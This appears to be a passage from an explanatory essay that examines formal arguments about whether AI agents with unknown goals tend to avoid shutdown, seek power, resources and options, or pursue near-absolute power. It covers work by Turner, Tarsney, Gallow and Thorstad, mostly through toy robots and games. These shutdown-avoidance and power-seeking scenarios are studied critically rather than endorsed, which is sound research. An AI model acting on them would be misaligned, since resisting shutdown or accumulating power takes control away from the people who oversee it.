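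Turner and colleagues' own result about shutdown concerns γ = 1, where the agent maximises its long-run average reward. This average depends on the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state, so the hall, where the robot spends only one step, doesn't affect the comparison. The robot has four possible long-run patterns, one for each permanent state it can stay in.

For such agents, Turner and colleagues prove that if one set of long-run patterns contains a copy of another, an optimal policy is at least as likely to end up in the larger set, for most distributions. This requires that no state in either set also appears in an undominated pattern outside them. So these agents tend not to stay forever in any particular state if they could stay in another one instead. This result is modest by itself. It implies that a cleaning robot will probably not stay forever in the exact centre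 of the floor, but the robot may still cross that spot any number of times. Shutdown is different because an agent can't reach any other state from it, so an agent that will end up somewhere else has to avoid shutdown altogether.

Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, where the player dies by going left but can reach thousands of long-run patterns by going elsewhere. If we keep the rules of the game and permute the rewards, staying alive is better under most of the resulting reward functions, although most of them don't resemble the game's usual score.

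These results hold for optimal policies in finite environments whose state the agent can observe fully. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they state that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

### When more POWER is a detour

Turner and colleagues show in an appendix that optimal policies do not seek POWER by definition, even though POWER is an average of optimal values. They describe a choice in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, but the second is optimal twice as often.

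Suppose an agent can go from the start to either a lookout or a fork. At the fork, it must choose between two rooms that it can never leave. At the lookout, it can stay forever or move on to the fork. Let the rewards again be independent and uniform, with γ near 1. An agent at the fork can settle in the better of two states, so its POWER is 2/3. An agent at the lookout can settle in the best of three, so its POWER is 3/4.

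But the agent at the start has a particular reward function. One time in three, the lookout is the best of the three places to stay, and the agent goes there. Otherwise one of the rooms is best, and the agent goes straight to the fork because the lookout would only delay its arrival.

The theorem about optimal actions does not apply because the agent can reach the rooms by either route. The example also shows a general limitation of POWER, which averages over goals that different agents might have, although each agent acts on its own goal. The lookout is valuable to somebody who does not know the agent's goal because it keeps three possibilities open. But an agent that wants to live in one of the rooms has no use for the possibility of living at the lookout, so even in the formal model, a state can be useful on average without a particular agent pursuing it.

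POWER also assumes that the agent can work out how to use its options. There is a policy by which you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues imagine an agent with an astronomical number of possible actions. If it goes left, it can reach two permanent states, each by half of the actions available there. If it goes right, it can reach three, but two of them only by one specific action each. With uniformly distributed rewards, the right has a POWER of 3/4 and the left 2/3. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the two hard-to-reach states, so it can get an average of only 1/2 on the right, and the left gives it more power in practice. Turner and colleagues therefore define a version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows about, which requires information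 about the agent as well as the environment.

### Choice rules that do not maximise anything

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption that the agent chooses optimally. They simplify Pac-Man to three endings: a ghost kills the player, the player eats a cherry, or the player eats an apple. Suppose the utilities of these endings are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. An agent that maximises utility dies under the two orders that give death a utility of 10 and survives under the other four. Whenever it would choose death, we can make it choose survival by swapping death's utility with either the cherry's or the apple's.

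Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if some permutation of its inputs turns every input that favours the first set into one that favours the second. At least as many permutations of any input then favour the second set as the first. If n permutations have this effect, and no two of them ever produce the same input, then inputs that favour the second set outnumber those that favour the first by at least n to 1. The second set is therefore at least as likely as the first under at least n/(n + 1) of all permutations. The robot example has one such permutation for each of the three rooms. So at γ = 1, staying on is at least as good as shutting down under at least 3/4 of the permutations of any reward function. Getting that figure no longer requires uniform rewards.

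Suppose a set of options B contains n copies of a set A, in a sense similar to the one above, and the relabellings leave the full set of options unchanged. Turner and Tadepalli prove that B then has this n-to-1 advantage under all of the following rules:

- choosing an option with the highest expected utility;
- doing the same, but breaking ties at random;
- choosing an option with the lowest expected utility;
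- Boltzmann choice, in which the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility (divided by a constant), so that better options are more likely but no option is impossible;
- drawing k options at random and taking the best of them;
- satisficing, which means choosing at random among all options whose expected utility reaches a threshold;
- quantilising, which means choosing at random from the top fraction of options, such as the best tenth.

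They also prove a general version for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. A rule that picks an ending at random is trivially retargetable, because it is always more likely to pick from the larger set, but a rule that picks death regardless of the utilities is not retargetable.

The theorem can hold even when survival and death are equally likely under most of the orders. A satisficing Pac-Man with a threshold of 3 is certain to survive under the two of the six orders that give death a utility of 0. Under the other four, death and one of the fruits both pass the threshold, and it is as likely to die as to live. No order makes death more likely than survival, so the theorem holds, but it would be misleading to say that most utility functions make this agent prefer survival.

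If a rule looks only at utilities and not at what the outcomes are, it must choose each outcome equally often over all the permutations. With three endings, two of which require the player to survive, the player therefore survives two times in three on average, whether it maximises utility, minimises it or picks at random. The result is the same for all these rules because it depends on how we count outcomes. Thorstad uses this dependence to change the result. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, after which most reward functions favour entering it.

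Rationality still plays a part. The agents on the list may choose their endings badly or at random, but they all then do what is necessary to reach them. A utility minimiser that picks the apple because it is the worst ending still has to avoid the ghost to get there. This is Kant's point about indispensable means, and taking those means requires competence.

Turner and Tadepalli use another game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, to show what happens without that competence. Suppose that only one of the player's five initial actions, climbing down a ladder, does not lead to death. An agent that picks an action at random dies four times out of five. An agent that picks a random screen from all those the game could show after 1,000 steps, and then plays to reach it, will almost certainly climb down, because nearly all of those screens lie beyond the ladder. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference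 between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination.

The theorem applies to both agents, but it predicts death for the one that chooses among actions and survival for the one that chooses among final outcomes. So to use it, we need to know which of these an agent chooses among. Turner and Tadepalli argue that better training methods will produce systems that can be directed towards many different outcomes, but that is a claim about machine learning, not part of the proof. They say their results are less worrying if an agent's behaviour is retargetable only over actions or not at all, or if the agent is aligned with human interests.

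### Empowerment

Calculating POWER requires a distribution over goals. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv had already proposed a measure of control that doesn't need one. They treat an agent's actions as a message sent, and what it senses a certain number of steps later as the message received. The mutual information between the two is the average number of bits of information that the sensor reading gives about the actions. Empowerment is the maximum of this quantity over all ways of choosing the actions, known as the channel capacity. If the agent has no control over what it senses, its empowerment is zero.

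In a deterministic world the calculation is easy. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of sensor states the agent can reach. Assume that the robot can tell its six states apart:

- in the hall, looking one step ahead: 3 states, so log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits
- at the start, looking two steps ahead: 4 states, so log₂ 4 = 2 bits
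- after shutdown: 1 state, so log₂ 1 = 0 bits

Unreliable actions reduce these figures. A robot that chooses between two doors, but ends up behind the wrong one a tenth of the time, has about 0.53 bits of empowerment instead of 1. If it ends up behind the wrong one half the time, it has none, although it can still reach both rooms.

With uniform rewards, POWER and empowerment both rise with the number of rooms beyond the hall. If there are 1,000 rooms, the robot in the hall has almost 10 bits of empowerment and a POWER of about 0.999. If the rooms differ only in the colour of their wallpaper, and every reward function we consider possible assigns the same reward to all of them, the robot's POWER falls to 1/2, the same as after shutdown, but its empowerment is still almost 10 bits.

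Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that this difference can matter in practice. An assistant that maximises a person's empowerment may give them extensive control over things irrelevant to all their possible goals, instead of an interface that would let them achieve any of those goals. They compare empowerment with a measure based on a person's chances of achieving each of a set of goals, which is conceptually similar, but not identical, to POWER. In simulations of random environments, the two measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

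Turner and colleagues object that empowerment depends on an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead. Suppose an agent starts at a station with roads to two towns, and each town's only road leads back to the station. After an odd number of steps the agent could be in either town, so its empowerment is 1 bit, but after an even number it must be at the station, so its empowerment is 0 bits. Empowerment therefore doesn't converge as the number of steps grows. With uniform rewards, POWER converges to 7/12 as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues accept that empowerment could be fixed by considering the agent's whole path, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a version that does this.

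Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. In Klyubin and colleagues' example, a neurosurgeon may see that you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire, but this control adds nothing to your empowerment if you never perceive the result in any way. In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), they therefore describe empowerment as measuring the options that are both available and visible to an organism.

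Empowerment is defined without reference to goals, but this does not make it a better basis for an a priori derivation, because it measures an agent's situation and not what the agent will choose. Klyubin and colleagues proposed it as a utility function in its own right, and suggested that striving for it might help animals to survive. An agent built to maximise empowerment would seek options as its final goal. To show that agents with other final goals would also seek options, we would have to show that having more options serves those goals, and the lookout example shows that it need not. Looking two steps ahead, an agent has 2 bits of empowerment at the lookout and 1 bit at the fork, but two random agents in three go straight to the fork.

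## What expected utility theory implies about an agent with unknown goals

The POWER theorems concern agents that collect rewards as they move through a fixed set of states. Tarsney and Gallow drop this setup and ask what an expected utility maximiser with random goals will probably do. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that such an agent will seek power. Gallow also finds biases in the agent's choices, but none towards survival or resources as such. Much of the difference between their conclusions comes from how they describe outcomes.

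### Lotteries and random agents

In Tarsney's decision trees, a strategy specifies what the agent will do at every choice, possibly by tossing a coin. Each strategy gives every final outcome some probability, and Tarsney calls these probabilities together a lottery. Suppose a robot can enter a hall with doors to rooms A and B, or a corridor that leads only to room A. The only lottery available through the corridor is room A for certain, while the hall also allows room B for certain and every mixture of the two.

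An expected utility maximiser judges each branch of a decision tree by the best lottery available on it. It therefore ranks situations the same way regardless of how it reached them or what else it could have done. Tarsney takes this ranking to represent the agent's instrumental goals.

To capture ignorance about final goals, Tarsney puts three conditions on the distribution of utility functions. Swapping utilities between outcomes must not change how probable a utility function is. Every region of possible utility functions must have nonzero probability. Agents that are indifferent between all outcomes must have probability zero, because they have no goals. Tarsney does not require the utilities of different outcomes to be independent or to have any particular distribution. His random agent gets its utility function from some distribution that meets the three conditions, and it chooses at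 random when its options tie.

He then distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Suppose one of two branches offers more of something, such as power. Convergence on it is

- weak if a random agent is at least as likely to choose that branch as the other;
- strict if it is more likely to choose that branch;
- absolute if it chooses that branch with probability 1.

In each case this has to be true for every distribution that meets the conditions.

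### Four definitions of power

Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. He defines "wider" in four ways, and the strength of instrumental convergence depends on which definition we use.

| Definition | Branch X gives more power than branch Y if | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and at least one more | Strict, not absolute |
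| Interiority | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and every small change to those lotteries in any direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after we relabel the outcomes in Y's lotteries | Weak, not strict |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after we relabel the outcomes in Y's lotteries | Strict, not absolute |

The hall has more power than the corridor because it leads to both rooms, while the corridor leads only to room A. A robot that prefers room B enters the hall. A robot that prefers room A can get there either way, so it picks at random. If no robot values the rooms equally and the two preferences are equally likely, the probability that a robot enters the hall is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

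Tarsney's proof for the general case has the same structure. An agent cannot do worse on the larger branch, because everything on the smaller one is available there too. The larger branch also offers at least one lottery that the smaller one doesn't. Since agents can mix strategies, the lotteries on the smaller branch form a convex set, one with no dents or holes. A flat boundary separates any point outside such a set from the set, and this boundary corresponds to a utility function that ranks the extra lottery above everything on the smaller branch. Slightly different utility functions do the same, so there is a positive probability that an agent strictly prefers the larger branch. All other agents either share this preference or are indifferent and split evenly between the branches. The probability that an agent chooses the larger branch is therefore more than half.

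The proof for interiority is simpler. Suppose the smaller branch gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3, while the larger one also lets the agent move up to 0.1 of probability from any outcome to any other. Unless the agent is indifferent between all three, it can do better by moving probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. The same argument works whenever the larger branch lets the agent shift its favorite lottery from the smaller branch a little in every direction. Only agents that are indifferent between all outcomes gain nothing, and they have probability zero.

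These results are weaker when one branch contains a copy of the other only after outcomes are relabelled. Relabelling does not affect the odds, since a random agent is as likely to favour one outcome as another, and adding lotteries cannot make a branch less attractive, so weak convergence still holds. But in an example from Tarsney, the extra lottery makes no difference. One branch gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The first of these lotteries is a copy of the first branch with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, and the second is extra. Yet every agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 takes the first branch, and every agent with the opposite preference takes the second, so the odds are even.

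If the second branch also allows small shifts in every direction, the agents that are almost indifferent between outcomes 1 and 2 but care about outcome 3 choose it too. They are enough to put the second branch ahead, which is why permuted interiority gives strict convergence. An agent that strongly prefers outcome 1 still takes the first branch.

Tarsney argues that his results also bear on what agents will give up for power. This is his reply to the possible objection that his definition, like those Gallow criticizes, makes power trivially useful. Suppose an agent values the more powerful branch at 0.8 and the less powerful one at 0.7, but can reach the first only by risking an outcome worth 0. It will take the risk if the chance of that outcome is below 12.5 per cent. With interiority, every agent that is not totally indifferent will accept some risk, but no single level of risk is acceptable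 to all of them, since some gain almost nothing from the extra power.

Tarsney also concedes that real choices rarely satisfy inclusion or interiority, because most actions close off some possibilities that other actions leave open. He defends the results as idealisations, like theorems about free information or infinitely repeated games.

### The limits of any ranking

A more useful measure would rank every pair of situations by power and predict that random agents will tend to choose the higher-ranked one, but Tarsney proves that no such measure exists.

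Suppose there are four outcomes. On one branch, the agent can remove an outcome of its choice, which leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. On the other, it can raise one outcome to 1/2, which leaves the others with 1/6 each. An easily satisfied agent gives three outcomes a utility of 1 and the fourth 0. A hard-to-satisfy agent gives one outcome 1 and the others 0. Their best expected utilities are:

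| | Remove an outcome | Raise an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easily satisfied agent | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard-to-satisfy agent | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily satisfied agent wants to rule out the one bad outcome, and the hard-to-satisfy agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Their choices depend on how many outcomes they like, not which ones, because the agent decides which outcome to remove or make more likely. Tarsney's conditions don't determine that number. A distribution can put nearly all its probability on agents of the first kind or nearly all on agents of the second, with the small remainder spread over everything else. A random agent then almost certainly removes an outcome under the first distribution and raises the probability of one under the second. Ranking either branch higher contradicts one of these distributions, and ranking them equal contradicts both.

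Tarsney considers a natural numerical measure of power, which averages the highest probability the agent can give to each possible set of outcomes. In this example the two branches have exactly the same average, about 0.65, although an agent's choice between them may be almost certain.

Near-absolute power is an exception, because agents with very different utility functions all value it highly. An agent that can bring about any outcome for certain can have its favourite, and no situation is better than that. If it can instead give any outcome it chooses a probability of 0.99, and the other three share the remaining 0.01 equally, the hard-to-satisfy agent gets 0.99 and the easily satisfied one about 0.997. Both prefer this to raising one outcome's probability to 1/2. The easily satisfied agent would still rather remove its one bad outcome, because that guarantees it a utility of 1.

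Whether they will try to get such power depends on their chance of success and on what they already have. Suppose a failed attempt leads to an outcome worth 0, and the alternative is to raise an outcome to 1/2. The hard-to-satisfy agent makes the attempt if its chance of success is above about 51 per cent, and the easily satisfied agent if its chance is above about 84 per cent. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence is more predictive if future AI agents have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. He thinks it may predict rather little if they live among many other powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life.

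### Random desires in small and grand worlds

Gallow assigns utilities to worlds, meaning complete ways things might turn out as far as the agent knows. He assumes that we expect every world to satisfy the agent's desires equally well, that our probability distribution for each world's utility is symmetric around the expected value, and that we can't learn anything about some worlds' utilities from those of others.

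From these assumptions he derives that, for any two one-off acts whose expected consequences differ, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. This holds whether the acts are "buy a paperclip" and "buy a stapler" or "take the money" and "burn it", because any set of desires can be reflected around the average, so that a world valued 0.2 above it moves to 0.2 below. The reflected desires are exactly as probable as the originals, and they reverse the agent's preference between the two acts.

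This depends on the symmetry assumed. Tarsney's looser conditions allow nearly all agents to be easily satisfied, with three good outcomes out of four. Suppose one act guarantees the first outcome, and another gives each of the other three a probability of 1/3. If the first outcome is good, as it is about three times in four, the first act is worth 1 and the second only 2/3, so a random agent chooses the first act about 75 per cent of the time. If nearly all agents are instead hard to satisfy, a random agent chooses the second act about 75 per cent of the time. Gallow's reflection makes the two kinds of agent equally likely. It also makes a random agent equally likely to choose either option in the earlier choice between removing an outcome and raising one.

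With three or more acts, the odds that an agent with unknown goals prefers a given act depend on whether worlds that differ only in what the agent did count as different. Suppose an agent can press one button for each of several prizes, or another button that gives out one of the prizes at random. If only the prize matters, no agent strictly prefers the random button, because pressing the button for its favourite prize is always at least as good. Gallow calls this a "small world" decision, because different acts can lead to the same world. In a "grand world" decision, the worlds also differ in what the agent did. Winning a prize by luck is then different from choosing it, and some agents will prefer to win by luck. Gallow proves that in a grand world decision, every available act is the single best one for infinitely many desires.

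He thinks grand worlds are the right setting for Bostrom's argument. If an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might pause to repurpose humanity's atoms, we should not rule out in advance that it would prefer not to interrupt its calculation.

### The bias against chance

Gallow's next result requires a stronger assumption, that the utilities of all worlds are drawn independently from the same normal distribution. If an act leads to one world for certain, its expected utility is the utility of that world, which may be very high or very low. If an act might lead to any of a hundred worlds, its expected utility is an average of their utilities, which tends to be near the middle of the distribution. So in a grand-world decision, acts with more predictable results are more likely to have the highest expected utility, and also more likely to have the lowest.

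He measures predictability by squaring the probabilities of the worlds an act might lead to, adding them up and taking the square root. A certain result scores 1, a coin toss about 0.71 and a hundred equally likely results 0.1. Suppose an agent chooses between two acts with certain results and a third act. Its probability of choosing the third act is:

- 33.3 per cent if that act also has a certain result
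- about 30 per cent if it is a coin toss between two worlds
- just over 25 per cent if it leads to one of a hundred equally likely worlds

The last figure is close to the minimum. Gallow proves that when an agent has n acts to choose from in a grand-world decision, it chooses each with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, even without the bell curve. Each act has a one-half chance of being better than any given alternative, and if it is better than one, it is more likely to be better than the next. With three acts, the minimum is 1/4. The act with a hundred possible results is chosen only slightly more often than that because its value hardly varies, so it is best only when both alternatives are below average.

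The floor offers little reassurance about dangerous agents. If one of three available acts is a catastrophe, an agent with random desires chooses it at least a quarter of the time. This is unrelated to convergence, since the same floor applies to the harmless acts. The floor also falls quickly as the number of acts grows, to about 1 in 500,000 with 20 acts.

Gallow sees no general link between the bias against chance and the goals on Bostrom's list. An agent that improves its own mind may not know what it will decide afterwards, so cognitive enhancement could leave more to chance. Keeping the agent alive could also leave more to chance if the agent is novel and disruptive.

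### More choices later

The third bias appears when choices come in sequence. Gallow imagines a game that offers a different prize each day. The agent can take that day's prize and end the game, or wait for the next one. With ten prizes, the agent waits on the first day nine times in ten.

An agent that picks a whole plan and sticks to it has ten plans to choose from, only one of which takes the first prize. An agent that plans around what its later self will choose compares the first prize with the best of the other nine. The two agents are equally likely to take the first prize in this game, but Gallow warns that they may show the bias to different degrees in other games.

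Gallow and Tarsney agree here. If we swap the first prize with one of the others, the outcome of taking the first prize becomes one the agent could get by waiting. This meets the condition of permuted inclusion, so Tarsney's random agent is also at least as likely to wait as to take the prize. Gallow finds a further bias towards keeping one's desires, which has a similar source.

However, an option that leads to more choices can also put the agent's survival at risk. In another of Gallow's examples, the agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Suppose each way the game can end is a separate world, and the values the agent assigns to these worlds are normally distributed. If the agent may play only once, it is equally likely to play or take the safe option. If it may play twice,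 it starts playing about 64 per cent of the time, because playing can give it another choice. Gallow concludes that a bias towards possible later choices is not a bias towards self-preservation.

This result depends on treating survival after one round as a different world from survival after two. If the only outcomes are life and death, agents that prefer life take the safe option and agents that prefer death play, so the odds of playing are even however many rounds there are. Under Tarsney's definitions of power, playing does not give an agent more power by inclusion either, because a player gives up the certainty of staying alive.

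### Survival, information and resources

Tarsney argues that survival usually gives an agent more power by inclusion. A dead agent cannot act, so only one lottery is open to it. A living agent could presumably get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it can also choose others.

For that to work, being dead must have the same outcome as being alive and idle. In a grand world the two outcomes differ, since only one contains a living agent. More generally, an agent in a grand-world decision can never get the results of one act by choosing another, so inclusion fails for every pair of acts. Interiority also fails, with or without relabelling, because it requires lotteries that give every outcome a nonzero probability, including the outcomes of acts the agent didn't choose. Of Tarsney's four definitions, only permuted inclusion can still apply.

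Survival can still have an advantage in a grand world, but the size of that advantage depends on the details. Suppose death leads to one world for certain, survival leads to a choice between two others, and values again follow the bell curve. The agent then chooses to survive two times in three. If each of the survivor's two plans could instead lead to any of a hundred equally likely worlds, with no world shared between the plans, the agent chooses to survive only about 52 per cent of the time, because the added uncertainty offsets most of the benefit of the extra choice.

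The disagreement about information and better minds has the same source. Tarsney treats learning as a way to expand one's options, because an agent that learns something for free can always ignore it. For example, an agent might face two closed boxes, one containing a pen and the other a torch, and be able to open one at random or look inside both before choosing. If only the object matters, looking first is better for every agent that prefers one object to the other. If getting a pen by looking counts as a different outcome from getting one by luck, the probability that the agent prefers to look first is about 70 per cent. If we treat looking as a single act that yields a pen or a torch with equal probability, without modelling the choice that follows, the probability drops to 50 per cent. Gallow's worry that an improved agent cannot foresee its own choices is closest to this last description,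 whereas Tarsney assumes that the agent knows it will keep its utility function and keep maximising it.

Tarsney and Gallow disagree less about resources than one might expect. Tarsney suggests that money, energy or computing power could expand an agent's options in every direction, but he calls the connection more tenuous than it is for survival or information, because few resources help with every possible end. The connection also holds only if the agent sacrifices nothing to get the resources, so Gallow's point about what agents give up to pursue useful things still applies.

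Tarsney briefly considers agents that care about their own acts as well as the results. Such an agent might dislike seeking power so much that it refuses to do so even when power would serve its other goals. He accepts that convergence could therefore never be absolute for these agents. But if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, he thinks it natural to suppose that it is as likely to be attracted to power-seeking as averse to it. The two would cancel out on average, and agents might still be more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. In the boxes example, the probability that they do so falls from 100 to 70 per cent once they can care about how they got the object. Tarsney leaves a full investigation to future work.

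Gallow is right that we cannot assume that agents care only about results. But assigning independent values to grand worlds is not neutral either, because it makes the difference between finding a pen by looking and finding one by luck matter as much, on average, as the difference between a pen and a torch. If agents care only a little about how they got the object, the probability that they look first is close to 1. The strength of the convergence therefore depends on how much agents care about the way they achieve things, and we cannot learn that from either set of assumptions about random goals.

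### Do capable agents maximise expected utility?

Both philosophers assume that capable AI systems will maximise expected utility. The usual reason for expecting this is that any other agent can be exploited. Suppose somebody prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They will pay a little to swap C for B, a little more to swap B for A, and more again to swap A for C, which they had at the start. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson investigates arguments of this type, which aim to show that a person who violates some requirement of rationality would, in some possible situation, pay for something they could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what choices they faced. Some AI safety researchers have concluded that training and competition will remove such weaknesses, leaving an expected utility maximiser.

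The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that none of the theorems people cite for this conclusion establishes it. The best known is due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences between lotteries meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
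- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the lottery is the same.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers a gamble between X and Z to Y if X is likely enough, and prefers Y to the gamble if Z is likely enough.

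Losses and exploitation do not appear in the theorem. Another result, the complete class theorem, does concern strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose you can't decide between a week in the mountains and a week by the sea. If you were indifferent, adding a free coffee to the mountain trip would make you prefer it. If you still have no preference with the coffee added, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete.

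A trader could try to exploit this. You start with the mountains and a coffee. You swap them for the sea, then swap the sea for the mountains without a coffee, since you have no preference between the options in either swap. You are now worse off, but your preferences didn't require you to make the second swap. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. If you know what trades are coming, can plan ahead and have transitive strict preferences, this policy protects you from every trap of this kind and never requires you to act against a preference. According to Thornley, Gustafsson's arguments for the other three conditions assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences.

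An agent with this policy does not fit Tarsney's model, in which agents rank situations without regard to their past choices. This agent's willingness to accept the mountains without a coffee depends on whether it has previously turned down the mountains with one.

A commenter on Thornley's essay replied with a small theorem about an agent that can put a price on moving from any possible world to any other. If no series of trades can bring the agent back to where it started with less money, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that an agent without cycles may still be far from maximising expected utility. The commenter acknowledged that the set-up assumes completeness. The two agreed on the more important point that arguments about exploitation cannot by themselves establish that an AI system will have goals.

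Even if inconsistent preferences make an agent exploitable, this may not matter much in practice. An agent with cyclic preferences loses money only if someone discovers the cycle and can offer the right trades, and there are easier ways to exploit an agent, such as lying to it. Making every preference consistent also takes computation that a developer could use to make the system better at its job. Committees that vote by majority can have cyclic preferences even when every member is consistent, yet many successful organisations use them. Optimisation might therefore produce systems that are roughly consistent in the situations where inconsistency harms them most. That conclusion is weaker than the theorems about random agents require, and Tarsney himself is sceptical of the argument from exploitation.

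Grand worlds create a further problem because their outcomes include everything the agent did, so almost any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, an agent that pays to swap A for B, B for C and C for A maximises expected utility if it assigns a utility of 1 to that exact series of swaps and 0 to everything else. So we can infer almost nothing about a system's behaviour from the fact that it maximises expected utility unless we also restrict what it might care about. In Gallow's results, a probability distribution over desires provides this restriction.

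Doubts about expected utility do not undermine every convergence result. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers several other rules of choice, and the argument for interiority does not require complete preferences. An agent with gaps in its preferences can still improve a lottery by moving probability to an outcome it strictly prefers. If it strictly prefers at least one outcome to another, everything on the smaller branch is worse than something on the larger one. Inclusion alone proves less. A robot with a preference gap between rooms A and B has no preference between the hall and the corridor, and if there is a small toll for the hall, its preferences do not settle whether it will pay.

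## Whether "most goals" has a definite meaning

Turner and colleagues' theorems about power and the results about random agents share the premise that if we do not know what an agent wants, we treat every outcome alike. Tarsney thinks that ignorance of an agent's goals "seems to license" this. Gallow reaches a similar assumption from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that an intelligent agent could have any final goal. He reasons that if we can infer nothing about an agent's desires from its intelligence, we should think of them as a random draw from all possible desires.

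The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, though, and doesn't imply any probabilities. A coin can land heads, tails or on its edge, but that doesn't give each outcome a probability of one third. We need a further principle to get from having no idea which outcome is the favourite to treating all outcomes as equally likely to be the favourite.

### The principle of indifference

According to the principle of indifference, if you have no reason to think one possibility more likely than another, you should give them equal probabilities. This works well for a die, because everyone agrees on what the possibilities are. In other cases the probabilities depend on how you list the possibilities. Suppose somebody draws a ball from a bag and you don't know what the bag contains. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the probability of red is 1/2. If they are "red", "blue" and "some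 other colour", it is 1/3, although you have learned nothing new about the bag.

A similar problem arises with quantities. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. If every length is equally likely, half the cubes have sides shorter than 50 centimetres. If every volume is equally likely, only an eighth of them do.

Either problem could affect a claim about most goals. The cube problem would arise if the result depended on how we spread probability over the utilities, but often it doesn't. One example is the robot that can either shut down or enter a hall with three rooms, with γ near 1. If the rewards for the four permanent states are independent and come from the same continuous distribution, each state has a one-in-four chance of being the best, whatever that distribution is. The theorems of Turner and colleagues also avoid the problem, because they count the permutations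 of any starting distribution.

Counting permutations does not help with the bag problem, however, because we need a list of outcomes before we can permute anything.

### Dividing the same outcomes differently

The robot stays on with probability 3/4 because three of its four permanent states are rooms. If it can instead shut down in any of nine parking bays, and we count each bay as a separate state, then only three of the 12 permanent states are rooms, and the probability that it stays on is 1/4. We could also count just two outcomes, "on" and "off", or divide each room into 100 positions.

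| Description of the outcomes | Off states | On states | Probability of staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| On or off | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Off, or one of three rooms | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| Nine bays, or one of three rooms | 9 | 3 | 25% |
| Nine bays, or one of 300 positions | 9 | 300 | 97% |

Starting from a different distribution does not restore the original figure. With nine bays and three rooms, a bay is the best permanent state in three quarters of the permutations of any reward function without ties. The theorems are correct under each of these descriptions, but they support opposite predictions.

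It is probably true that hardly any agent would care where it is parked once it is off, so one could treat the nine bays as a single outcome. But that relies on a claim about what agents want, which the symmetry assumption rules out. If we can swap the utilities of any two outcomes, an agent is no more likely to value two bays alike than to value a bay and a room alike. Gallow's independence assumption has the same consequence, since we could infer nothing about how an agent feels about one bay from learning that it loves another. We don't reason this way about strangers. If we know only that somebody likes one brand of lemonade, we expect them to like other brands too.

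Suppose a proportion p of agents care about each bay separately, while the rest treat all nine as the same. The probability that the robot stays on is then 3/4 − p/2, which is below one half if p is more than one half. We cannot work out p from our ignorance.

Whether the robot can choose its bay also matters. Suppose an attendant pushes the robot into a random bay after it shuts down. The value of shutting down is then the average of nine rewards. If rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution, the probability that the robot stays on rises to about 86 per cent, because the average of nine rewards is seldom higher than the best of three. Dividing an outcome into more states makes it more attractive to an agent with randomly drawn rewards only if the agent can choose among those states.

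### Dreamland

Thorstad turns this problem into a dilemma. He starts with an environment in which an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down, which puts it in a single state it can never leave. He then replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent can move from any state to any other in one step but can never get out. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

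If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The theorem about actions then implies that, for most reward distributions, entering Dreamland is at least as likely to be optimal as entering either room.

Defenders of the theorem could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland. Thorstad argues that the danger would then be easy to remove, since we would only have to teach agents about Dreamland. Or defenders could say that any sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much the same and value them similarly. He has considerable sympathy for this answer, but points out that it abandons the style of argument that made shutdown look unattractive. If a thousand ways of counting sheep should carry little more weight than one, we cannot conclude much from shutdown being only one state.

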